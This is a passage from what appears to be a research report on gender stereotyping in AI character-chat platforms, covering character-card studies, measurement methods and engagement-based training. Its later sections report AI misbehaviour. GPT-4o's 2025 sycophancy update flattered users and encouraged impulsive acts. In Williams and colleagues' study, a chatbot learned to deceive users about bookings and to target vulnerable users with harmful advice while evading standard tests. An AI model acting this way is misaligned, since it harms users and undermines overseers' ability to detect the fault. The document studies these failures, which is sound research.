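This is the best evidence in the study, because the students read whole greetings from a random sample and not just the most distinctive phrases. They judged the user less powerful than the others two and a half times as often as more powerful. Still, they judged the user less powerful in fewer than half of cases, and no more feminine than the others in most.

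Lee and Joseph don't report how often a greeting made the user both weaker and more feminine. Based on the published percentages, it could be anywhere from none to a third of the judgements. Lee and Joseph also don't report how often the two students agreed on this task.

The two questions may also have influenced each other. Greetings rarely state the user's gender, so the students often had to infer it, and a student who had just marked the user as weak may have been more likely to assume the user was a woman. A boyfriend character doesn't reliably indicate a female user either. Only 12% of the popular cards that Kieserman and colleagues studied gave a sexual identity, but the most common one was "gay", at 36% of those cards. Card writers may mention sexuality mainly when the character isn't straight, so we can't extend that figure to the other cards. It would be better to ask one group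 of readers about power and another about gender.

### Weighting characters by use

Most characters have a small audience. The median character in Lee and Joseph's crawl had 373 interactions, while "Billionaire CEO" had 215 million. A count that weights every character equally measures what people write, but it is a poor measure of what they read and reply to.

Kieserman and colleagues dealt with this by coding two samples. The first contained 1,000 random English-language characters, with a median of 796 interactions. The second combined the 1,000 characters with the most interactions and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, leaving 1,468 after duplicates were removed, with a median of 28.8 million interactions.

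| Content of the card | Popular sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| Character from an existing film, game or other work | 39% | 57% |

Violence, possessiveness and organised crime were all more common among the popular characters. When a card contained violence, the character was more often violent towards the user than the user towards the character. Characters from existing works were less common in the popular sample, so the appeal of famous villains to fans doesn't fully explain the difference.

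Researchers can combine samples like these into a single figure by weighting each character by its use:

share of use = interactions with characters that carry the trope ÷ all interactions

Lee and Joseph's crawl shows how much this can matter. As we saw, 1.6% of its characters drew over 80% of the interactions, partly because a platform's ranking gives popular characters more exposure. Suppose that 40% of those popular characters carry some trope, and 10% of the rest do. Taking the popular group's share of interactions as exactly 80%, and assuming that characters with and without the trope are equally busy within each group:

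share of characters = 0.016 × 0.40 + 0.984 × 0.10 ≈ 10%

share of interactions = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 34%

Someone who samples cards at random would call the trope uncommon, even though it appears in a third of users' interactions. The 40% and 10% figures are hypothetical, and the real differences in the table are smaller. If moderately popular characters fall between the two samples, the weighted share for power imbalance is between 16% and 26%.

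Weighting also changes how researchers should draw the sample. A random thousand cards would contain only about 16 from the top 1.6%, and those 16 would determine four-fifths of the weighted result. In the example, the margin of error would be roughly

1.96 × √(0.80² × 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.19

or 19 percentage points either way. Coding 500 popular cards and 500 others takes the same amount of work and cuts the margin to about 3.5 points. In practice both margins would be wider, since a handful of characters dominate even within the popular group.

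What the weights measure is also uncertain. Lee and Joseph treat the platform's interaction counter as the number of separate chats, but Kieserman and colleagues describe it as the number of messages exchanged. If it counts messages, one user who sends 5,000 adds more to the count than a thousand people who each try a character briefly. The counter also accumulates over a character's lifetime, which favours older characters. Upvotes are an alternative, but their correlation with interactions was 0.72 in Kieserman and colleagues' data, so the characters with the most upvotes will often differ from those with the most interactions.

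To study the feedback loop, researchers would ideally weight each character by the number of its messages that enter training. Only the company knows that number, and filters and caps like Meta's can make it differ greatly from public popularity. Outside researchers should therefore report both the weighted and unweighted shares and say which counter they used.

### Common tropes and rare hate

Public concern about user-made characters often centres on openly hateful ones. *Character Flaws* (2025), a report by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, gives some idea of how many there are. Graphika searched five platforms, including Character.AI, for keywords related to violent extremism and for slurs against Black and Jewish people, and counted the characters that were active at the end of January 2025.

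All five platforms had hateful or extremist characters. The analysts found six versions of Adolf Hitler and about a dozen dehumanising portrayals of Black or Jewish people that seemed to exist for users to abuse. But no platform had more than 50 hateful or extremist characters, out of tens or hundreds of thousands.

On a platform with 100,000 characters, 50 hateful characters would be 0.05%. If 16% of the characters had a power imbalance, as in Kieserman and colleagues' random sample, that would be 16,000. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different methods and mostly different platforms. Graphika's count is also a minimum, because a keyword search misses characters whose creators avoid the keywords. But the search would have to miss more than 99% of hateful characters for them to be as common as characters with a power imbalance.

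A character that invites racist abuse can do serious damage even with a small audience, so the numbers don't mean that the two kinds of character are equally harmful. They do affect what a filter can accomplish. Software can look for slurs and the names of mass killers, but the greeting in which the billionaire looks up, annoyed, at his late assistant contains neither, and a moderator who read it alone would have no reason to remove it. The stereotype appears only when thousands of users make the boss a man and the assistant a woman. Deleting every character that Graphika found could still leave this pattern in a platform's training data.

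### The case that this is ordinary romance fiction

Lee and Joseph used software to group greetings by theme and found many about difficult boyfriends and husbands, ranging from supportive to abusive. Other groups involved arranged marriages to princes or mafia bosses, or a boyfriend who would rather play video games than talk to the user. The most popular romantic theme was much gentler, with two shy people who have a crush on each other at school. (These groupings are approximate. Human readers chose the same theme as the software for 69% of greetings, against 20% by chance, and the software ignored greetings longer than 500 letters.)

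One can therefore object that researchers have found the conventions of an existing genre and called them a bias. Lee and Joseph take this objection seriously, and say the tropes closely resemble existing romance fiction, which, as we saw, some feminist scholars think can challenge gender roles.

The plot often starts with an unequal relationship. One card in Kieserman and colleagues' data describes an abusive man who hates the user until the user finds a way to make him fall in love. A critic could reasonably see a woman learning to put up with abuse, and a reader of the genre could reasonably see a heroine who wins.

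People also have their own reasons for playing these scenes. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums where Character.AI users talk. Some users wanted to experience being loved for the first time. One user replayed situations that had set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt. Some disliked it when characters turned sexual without warning, but complaints about too little sexual content were far more common.

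Other characters let users try out an identity. Lee and Joseph found groups of greetings that cast the user as a transgender person coming out, or as someone who changes gender by magic. These would be counted together with the submissive assistants under a crude measure of "gendered content".

Young users' own accounts show even more variety. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) read 4,172 self-introductions on Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord. Half came from people who gave their age as 13 to 17. Based on the pronouns people listed, 35% were women, 27% were non-binary and 20% were men, and the rest didn't say. Of those under 18, 59% said they had made a character.

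From these introductions and 148 further posts by young users, the researchers derived seven types of character:

- The Soother comforts the user, for instance before an exam.
- The Narrator runs a story with a whole cast.
- The Trickster is for taboo jokes and testing limits.
- The Icon copies a celebrity or a fictional hero.
- The Dark Soul is troubled, cruel or both.
- The Proxy stands in for someone the user knows, such as an annoying sister.
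- The Mirror is a version of the user.

None of these types depends on a powerful man and a weaker woman, and boyfriend and girlfriend characters rarely came up. That doesn't refute the studies of cards, because Blake and colleagues point out that young people may have left out romance because of stigma or for privacy. They also don't say how common each type was, and their sample is of unusually keen users. The data in all three studies of Character.AI predate November 2025, when the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats, so the mix of characters may have changed.

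A card records who has more power when the chat starts, but some users play in order to reverse those positions. One example is Alice the Bully, the fourth most used character in Lee and Joseph's crawl, with 259 million chats. In her greeting she bumps into the user on purpose and calls them a dweeb, so a coder would mark the user as less powerful. But a 15-year-old in Blake and colleagues' study had discovered her through a video about putting her in her place, and the researchers interpret this kind of play as verbal sparring. Alice is also a girl, so the powerful character isn't always male.

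The objection is right that a popular trope doesn't prove harm, or even that its fans approve of it outside fiction. There is less support for its claim that nothing unusual is going on, because none of these studies applied its codes to romance novels or fan fiction. Character cards might be more stereotyped than human-written romance, less so, or about the same. Someone could find out by coding popular and random samples from a fan-fiction archive with Kieserman and colleagues' definitions.

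Even a perfect match would leave open whether a model that trains on thousands of mafia chats keeps the domineering men inside that genre.

Some Reddit users have speculated that chats change the model, so that characters pick up habits from other people's conversations. Young users in Blake and colleagues' study complained that characters became jealous even when the card described them differently, turned other kinds of story into romances, and assumed that every user was a "she". These complaints don't establish how often the behaviour occurs or where it came from. But they concern what the model adds to a card, which researchers can measure only by running the characters and examining their replies.

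## Measure what the model adds when it plays a character

Every reply from a character combines what the card's author wrote with what the model made up. Researchers can estimate the model's contribution by running the same character many times and changing one thing at a time. Four comparisons are useful:

- In a counterfactual swap, both versions of the card contain the author's other requests, so those can't explain a difference in the replies.
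- A sparse card leaves something out, such as gender, and researchers count how the model fills the gap.
- Human-written replies to the same card show what a person would have added.
- A blank card contains no character at all, so the replies come from the default persona.

### One swap in full

An invented card for a character called Head Chef reads, "A man who runs a hotel kitchen. Strict, tired, proud of the food." The greeting is "You're the new cook? Service starts in ten minutes." The swapped card replaces "a man" with "a woman" and is otherwise identical. The researcher answers both greetings with "Sorry, I've burnt the sauce."

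Suppose the male chef replies: "Bin it and start again. I didn't spend fifteen years winning a star for this food to lose it over a sauce." The female chef replies: "Oh, love, we've all done it. Start again and I'll stay with you. I was up all night with my little one, so we're both half asleep."

The researcher then fills in a scoring sheet, with features chosen before reading any replies:

| Feature of the reply | On the card? | Male chef | Female chef |
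|---|---|---|---|
| Is strict with the user | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Seems tired | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Shows pride in the food | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Comforts the user | No | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions career success | No | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions children | No | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows show what the model added. The top row also matters because the author asked for a strict chef, but the model didn't play the woman as strict.

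The model would write something different next time, so the researcher collects many replies and turns each row into a rate:

swap effect = share of replies with the feature (woman) − share with the feature (man)

If 30 of 200 replies from the female chef mention children and 6 of 200 from the male chef do, the effect is 15% − 3% = 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. That result would apply only to this chef. Supporting a claim about the model requires testing many different cards, and the margin of error should then reflect how much the effect varies between them.

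In a romance card, changing "boyfriend" to "girlfriend" also turns a straight couple into a gay one if the user is a woman. Researchers should state the user's gender and test all combinations of user and character gender. Names cause a similar problem because they can suggest age or class as well as gender, so researchers should use several names or none.

### What the model does with a sparse card

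Swapping a character's gender can show whether the model portrays men and women differently, but not which gender the model chooses when the persona's author doesn't specify one. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes a test of that default, in which models received only answers to a personality test and had to create a person to match. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, made every person male, and the much larger Llama 3.1-70B made 78% male.

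Models also fill in jobs, tastes and family life. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and asked for six pieces of writing, such as a dating profile and a description of the user's flat. A separate model then judged 143,616 claims in the results against the three facts. The examples in this table are invented, for a user who has mentioned being a nurse and going climbing:

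| Label | Meaning | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Repeats a stated fact | "Works as a nurse" | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | "Is fairly fit" | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on assumptions about a group | "Is a gentle woman" | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | "Has a sister in Leeds" | 31.1% |

The share of stereotyped and fabricated claims ranged from 27% to 59% across tasks, and was highest when the models had to imagine something they knew nothing about, such as the flat. It was also higher for users who fitted a stereotype (44.8%), like a female nurse who enjoys yoga, than for users who defied one (37.0%), like a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights.

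These labels also work for scoring character chats, but they need to be interpreted differently. An assistant shouldn't invent a sister for a real user, but a fictional character would be dull without relatives, habits or a past. Most details labeled as fabricated are therefore acceptable in fiction. The details labeled as stereotypes need closer examination, and swapping the character's gender can test whether that label is right. If the model makes male nurses just as gentle, it is following an idea about nurses rather than about women.

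### Real people and caricature

A model's additions to a character can be compared with a person's. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced a way to study such differences. It had models describe people from various groups and used weighted log-odds to find the words that distinguish each group from an unmarked default, such as White people. The descriptions could be stereotypical even when they were flattering.

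Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, used the same method on newer models and compared the models with real people. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day." GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing each participant. The prompts described each participant at four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, job, nationality and relationship status, making 1,512 personas.

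The words that set the models' Hispanic personas apart from their White ones included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage". For Black personas they included "resilience", "justice" and "jazz". Some of the distinctive words, such as "Hispanic", repeated the prompt, but the models added others, such as "salsa", themselves. In one example from Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, a chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. The human participants talked more about work, parenting, volunteering and health, though a real person might mention one or two of the chatbot's topics.

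The personas were also more positive in tone than the people. On a scale from −1 to +1, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, compared with 0.48 for the Hispanic participants.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the texts within a group differed from one another. They used embeddings of whole texts and averaged the distance between all pairs:

diversity = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of texts

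Cosine similarity is 1 for two texts whose embeddings point in the same direction. These are the scores when the prompt gave only the person's race:

| Group | Model personas | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

(With more than 20 texts, this formula can't give a score above about 1.05, so the team must have rescaled the results. The comparison between groups still holds if they rescaled every group in the same way.)

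Every Asian persona came from the same short prompt, while the Asian participants were different people, so some loss of variety was inevitable. The White personas varied much more, even though they also shared a prompt. A full profile raised the models' average diversity from 1.621 to 1.713, closing about a third of the gap with real people.

Adding the same traits to different characters from one group is good evidence of caricature, which means exaggerating a group's supposed traits until its members become interchangeable. If a character's card says she sings in a gospel choir, a reply about the choir is accurate. But if the model adds a choir to its replies for ten Black women with ten different cards, it is producing a caricature, even though each reply may look plausible by itself. A scoring sheet should therefore record how well each reply follows its card and, separately, how similar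 the additions are across cards.

But the human comparison has a weakness. The participants described themselves in a survey whose introduction didn't mention race, while the models were told to be a person of a given race. A novelist given the same instructions might also use "abuela". The fairest test would give human writers the cards and ask them to reply in character.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) comes closer to this, because participants compared ten personas written by experts in human-computer interaction with ten from a model. They found the AI personas more stereotypical and more positive, but also clearer, more consistent and more informative. A caricature may therefore get high ratings for general quality. This result may not hold everywhere. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), a study in Bangladesh, human responses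 got better ratings than the models' in every category of persona.

### A blank card as a control

A persona can also change how well a model performs a task. Gupta and colleagues showed this for mathematical and logical reasoning in *Bias Runs Deep* (2023). Cao, Sun and Yue extended the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2025). They tested three models on five kinds of task, including household chores in a simulated home, online shopping and a card game, and assigned them 23 identities that had nothing to do with the tasks.

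The biggest changes were in the card game:

| Model | No persona | White | Black | From Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 65.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.8 | 45.5 |

DeepSeek dropped 26.2 points when it played someone from Africa, but part of the drop may come from the extra text used to assign the identity and not from the identity itself. Cao and colleagues assigned each identity in a short exchange before the task and left out the whole exchange in the runs without a persona. Results from two other models also make a stereotype about ability a less certain explanation. Qwen did worst as a White person, and GPT-4o-mini did worse with every racial or geographic identity than with none.

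A blank card would help to separate the effects of format and identity. It should match the other cards in format and approximate length but describe nobody in particular. Comparing it with no card shows the effect of the format, and comparing it with the White or African persona shows the effect of the identity.

Cao and colleagues don't report significance tests either. In the simulated home, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell to 88% of its usual level when it played a man and rose to 108% when it played a woman, which fits the stereotype that women are better at housework. However, the scores in this task moved in steps of two points, which suggests there were 50 chores. If so, the two personas were only about five chores apart.

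Personas make much less difference on other tasks. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports only slight differences when models labelled hateful text. In one comparison, their accuracy with the best-performing persona was within 1.5 points of their accuracy without one. The worst personas could have lowered accuracy more, but the result is a reason not to assume that every persona changes every ability.

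Blank cards can also test the default persona. Researchers can request the manager-and-secretary story many times and count how often the man is in charge. On a commercial platform, the company's hidden instructions may influence the replies, so an outsider's blank card measures the whole product rather than the model alone. Repeating the requests on successive model versions would show whether the default changes.

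### Personality traits and gender

Cards often give a character's temperament as well as gender, and temperament may affect how gendered the writing becomes. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, had six models write 23,400 short texts, such as a teacher's lesson plan, in the role of working people in India. They varied the worker's gender, occupation (50 in total) and personality (nine traits, each in a high and a low version). They also collected texts with no personality specified, to separate a trait's effect from those of the job and gender.

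Each sentence got a score for the kind of language it contained:

score = similarity to male-stereotyped language − similarity to female-stereotyped language

Each text's score came from its most extreme sentence. Machiavellianism (a manipulative outlook), psychopathy, agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness clearly moved the scores towards the male side, while openness and emotionality moved them towards the female side. The effects were stronger in English, although the Hindi texts leaned more towards male language to begin with.

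A trait adds to stereotyping when it widens the gap between otherwise identical male and female characters. A positive shift alone doesn't show this, because a woman whose text becomes more "assertive" or "ambitious" is moving away from the stereotype of women. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that the manipulative and psychopathic personas do widen the gap, since the shift towards male language was larger when the character was a man. A platform full of ruthless bosses might therefore show more gender difference than one full of ordinary colleagues, even if both use the same model.

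The measure is open to doubt because agreeableness moved the scores away from the female side, even though "empathetic" and "cooperative" were on that side. Three people compared 50 pairs of texts in each language and judged the text with a personality to be more stereotyped than the neutral one in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. That supports the general finding that personality matters, but a stricter check would be whether the text scored as more stereotyped in each pair is also the one the readers chose.

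### Sixteen platforms tested

All of these experiments used cards that researchers wrote. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested characters that people use on 16 platforms, including Character.AI and JanitorAI. They took 100 popular and 100 random characters from each platform, 3,200 in total. They asked each one 50 questions from a set of 5,000 designed to provoke unsafe answers. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models.

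The questions covered 16 kinds of harm, including fraud and "unfair representation", the category closest to stereotyping. The general models gave almost no unsafe answers to the unfair representation questions, while the median platform gave unsafe answers to about 60% of them.

Wei and colleagues then used a language model to label each character's features, and compared characters with the average for their own platform:

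| Character feature | Unsafe answers compared with the platform's average |
|---|---|
| Villain or member of a criminal group | More than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About 13 points higher |
| The user's enemy | 8 points higher |
| Dislikes the user | 5 points higher |
| Victim of some harm | 3 points lower |
| The user's friend | 4 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About 10 points lower |
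| Child | 10 points lower |

Male, female and non-binary characters didn't differ significantly in safety, and race made almost no difference overall. This is reassuring about safety but is weak evidence about stereotypes, since a female character could refuse to explain fraud and still be submissive in every romance. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, significantly so on eight.

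A model that gives a cruel answer as a villain may be playing the part well. Wei and colleagues accept that fiction needs such characters but are concerned when a criminal character also gives advice that would work in real life.

The gap between 65.1% and 17.7% doesn't measure how much role-play alone contributes, because the general models answered without a character and the platforms also use different models, often fine-tuned to be more permissive. Asking a nearly blank character on each platform the same questions would show how unsafe the model is before it is given a personality.

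### When the replies depend on the user

So far the character has changed while the user stayed the same, but two people may also get different replies from the same character because of their names, stored memories or custom instructions. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) studied this by comparing ChatGPT's replies to the same request from users with different names.

Later work shows that the result depends heavily on how the model learns who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek et al., 2026) put 1,666 questions to seven models and signalled the user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways. It looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Twenty combinations showed a difference when the user stated the attribute outright, nine when the model saw earlier conversations by real people from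 each group, and only one when the system prompt (the background instructions that precede a chat) contained a name.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found the same instability with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Names led to little or no average difference in the responses to Black and White users. Dialect and explicit labels often led to a difference, but its direction could change. On legal questions, some cues made GPT-5.2 more favourable to Black users and others made it less so.

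A study that uses only names could therefore miss differences in how a model treats people, while one that uses only explicit labels could exaggerate the differences most people experience. Neither team tested role-play, where explicit labels are much more natural. Few people tell an assistant "I am a woman" before asking about overtime pay, but a character's opening message can easily cast the user as someone's wife. Character chats may be closer to the conditions in which Weeber and colleagues found the most differences.

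Memory complicates this further. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), putting a user profile in memory significantly changed how well 11 of 15 models understood emotional situations, and nearly all of those 11 got worse. Models can also store their own guesses about the user. In a small trial by Sun and colleagues, nine of the 12 models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred details per round of conversation, and the models that added the most rarely removed any. The trial covered only two invented users, and the models were instructed to keep existing details. Still, it shows how a model's guess that the user is a woman could stay in memory alongside persona preferences the user actually chose.

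For a character platform, the practical test is to keep the character card fixed and change the user's details instead. Researchers should test names, memories and custom instructions separately, much as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) separated custom instructions from memory when studying how ChatGPT responds to a user's politics. When they change the character, they should use a fresh account with memory turned off.

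### When a model does the scoring

Nobody can read 160,000 answers, so most of these studies rely on a language model as a judge. Its mistakes can be large enough to matter. Wei and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 500 answers. It caught 88% of the unsafe ones, but their published figures imply that it also flagged about 19% of the safe ones. If we know both rates, we can correct the total:

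true share ≈ (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the platforms, this gives (0.65 − 0.19) ÷ (0.88 − 0.19), or about 67%, close to the original figure. For the general models, it gives an impossible result, slightly below zero. The judge probably has a lower false-alarm rate on their answers, many of which are plain refusals, so a single rate doesn't fit both groups.

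Swap tests are especially vulnerable to a judge whose error rates differ between groups. Suppose that 10% of replies from both male and female characters are truly submissive, and the judge catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other replies from men and 15% of those from women, it will report 14.5% for men and 23.5% for women. The judge's bias would account for the entire nine-point gap. Researchers should compare the judge's labels with human labels separately for each group.

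Two examples from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* show how a judge can go wrong. In one, users named Latasha and Julie asked for a sentence with bad grammar, and both got one. The judge rated the pair 0.95 for harmful stereotyping, while the human raters gave it 0.00. In the other, Holly and Khadijah asked who the fastest man alive was. Holly's answer was a comic-book hero and Khadijah's was Usain Bolt. The judge rated this pair 0.88, and the human raters gave it −0.04. These were among the three largest disagreements, so they don't represent the judge's usual performance, but they suggest that a judge that is given the names may mistake an accidental difference for a stereotype.

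One remedy is to hide the character's group from the judge. Software can replace "he" and "she" with "they" before the judge scores whether the chef comforts the user, and the researcher can restore the genders afterwards. Clues such as "my husband" will sometimes remain, but the judge has less opportunity to apply its own assumptions.

Letting a model audit its own claims is also risky. When Sun and colleagues asked each model to do this, Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims stereotyped or fabricated, while the outside judge labelled 48.7% that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported the fewest such claims tended to make the most, but the pattern is uncertain with so few models. The outside judge agreed with a human annotator on 89.8% of 400 claims, which is encouraging, but with only one annotator we can't tell how much people would disagree about what counts as a stereotype.

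## Test whether engagement signals reward stereotyped replies

Suppose swap tests show that a platform's model makes female assistants apologise more than male ones. If apologetic replies from female assistants also earn higher scores in training, the next version will probably write more of them. If they earn lower scores, training could weaken the stereotype. Amplification through user feedback therefore depends on whether stereotyped replies score higher, which researchers can test by comparing replies that differ in little besides the stereotype.

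### How a reaction becomes a score

A reward model learns its Bradley-Terry scores from preference pairs by minimising

loss = −log σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply)

As before, σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Each pair raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the rejected reply's score, in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the choice people made. A choice the model assigned a 50% chance therefore moves the scores five times as much as one it assigned a 90% chance.

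Now suppose that the stereotyped reply wins a share *w* of pairs in which the two replies are otherwise equal. The upward and downward pushes balance when the model predicts exactly *w*, which happens at

score gap = log(w ÷ (1 − w))

This quantity is called the log-odds. It is zero when *w* is 50%, positive when people prefer the stereotyped reply and negative when they prefer the other one. The formula doesn't account for their reasons.

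Most users never compare two replies, so a platform usually has one reply and one reaction to it. Engineers can train a classifier to predict the probability *p* of the reaction and use log(p ÷ (1 − p)) as the score. If 80% of users continue the chat after a stereotyped reply and 76.6% continue after a neutral one, the scores differ by 0.2. For a rare reaction such as a heart, the same difference means about 22% more hearts.

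A user may continue a chat out of habit or confusion, as well as to find out how the story ends. One user chats every night until bedtime, regardless of the replies. Another types "Wait, who's Marcus?" because the model introduced a character without explanation. A metric based on whether users continue chatting counts both as successes, but counts someone who enjoys a tender farewell scene and then closes the app as a failure.

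### Chai's experiment with 10,000 new users per group

The character platform Chai tested signals like these on its users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with GPT-J, a model far weaker than today's. The researchers labelled replies using user behaviour instead of paying annotators. A reply counted as engaging under the simplest continuation label if the user sent another message. It counted as engaging under the retry label unless the user asked the chatbot to write it again.

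At each turn, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore measured the effect of selecting replies for engagement, without retraining the chatbot.

In the main test, Chai assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 each and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

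| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

(The margin of error for retention is about 4.5 points. The paper's abstract links the 30% gain in retention to conversations up to 70% longer, but in this test they were only 17% longer.)

Of the three labels, the one that lengthened chats most was the worst for user retention. In a test for stereotypes, the choice of label could even reverse the result. For example, a user tired of domineering boyfriends may ask for a new reply and then continue the story. Under the retry label, the domineering reply counts as a failure, but under the continuation label it may count as a success.

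Irvine and colleagues also found that delaying each reply by a second shortened conversations by 3%. Conversation length depends partly on things other than what the character says, so a fair comparison has to hold those constant too.

They also planned to alternate between retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. Chai has published little research since. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists no paper after January 2024 and no talk or blog post after February 2025, though it includes reward models and rejection sampling among the company's methods. According to Chai Research's *CHAI Secures Investment*, the app's daily users rose from 800,000 to 2 million after January 2024, and the average session grew from 60 to 90 minutes.

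### Hearts at Meta and thumbs at OpenAI

Meta's character team used engagement signals only to help select training replies, but another Meta team trained directly on an engagement signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team, working on the general Meta AI chatbot, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Users give hearts to about one message in 1,000. The hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including personal writing and bonding with the AI, and often came at the end of a chat.

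Han and colleagues combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They tested three versions of the model on live users. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The model's tone became more positive and "bubbly", while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the team optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

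Nobody had asked the model to say goodbye so often, but goodbyes were correlated with heart reactions in the data, and training strengthened the habit. A stereotype could spread in the same way if replies containing it tended to receive hearts, even if most users who gave them were reacting to something else.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

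In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs reactions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

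Before release, offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its checks and released the update. A company that checks only whether users like a new model could miss a rise in stereotypes for the same reason.

### What happens when only a few users reward a behaviour

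*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a case that is harder to notice than the GPT-4o episode, where ordinary users could see the change. The researchers had other language models play users and rate a chatbot's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on those ratings, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to encourage drug use when the simulated user wanted encouragement, and to claim that a failed booking had gone through.

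In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and give them harmful advice while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

Safeguards helped only partly. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them.

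If fans of one kind of romance reward a stereotype, a model might likewise learn to produce it mainly in that kind of story, and a general bias benchmark would miss it. Researchers should therefore take their test conversations from the platform's traffic. The risk of learned stereotypes is an inference, though. Williams and colleagues decided in advance what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback but doesn't measure how often real people give it.

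Later work with real people partly supports this. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ratings that people from many countries had given to chatbots. Two years after those ratings, 530 of the same people chatted with several versions of the model without knowing which was which. They preferred the fine-tuned versions, whose replies were also more sycophantic, wordier and more relationship-seeking.

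Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models much as people did, but they predicted individual judgements poorly and talked about different topics. A test of stereotypes that uses only simulated users could therefore be badly misleading.

This work makes it plausible that a trait can grow because users reward it, but none of it measured stereotypes, so researchers still have to find out whether users reward stereotyped replies.

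### Building matched pairs

A user playing the billionaire's new assistant might apologise for a late train. In one possible reply, the billionaire says, "Fetch my coffee, sweetheart, and leave the figures to the men upstairs." In the other, he says, "Fetch my coffee, then take the figures to the team upstairs." He is cold and bossy in both, as the card requires, but only the first assumes that the assistant is a woman and that finance is for men. If the stereotyped reply wins more often across many such pairs, the coldness can't be the reason.

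The test has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same conversation, with a record of which reply people chose.
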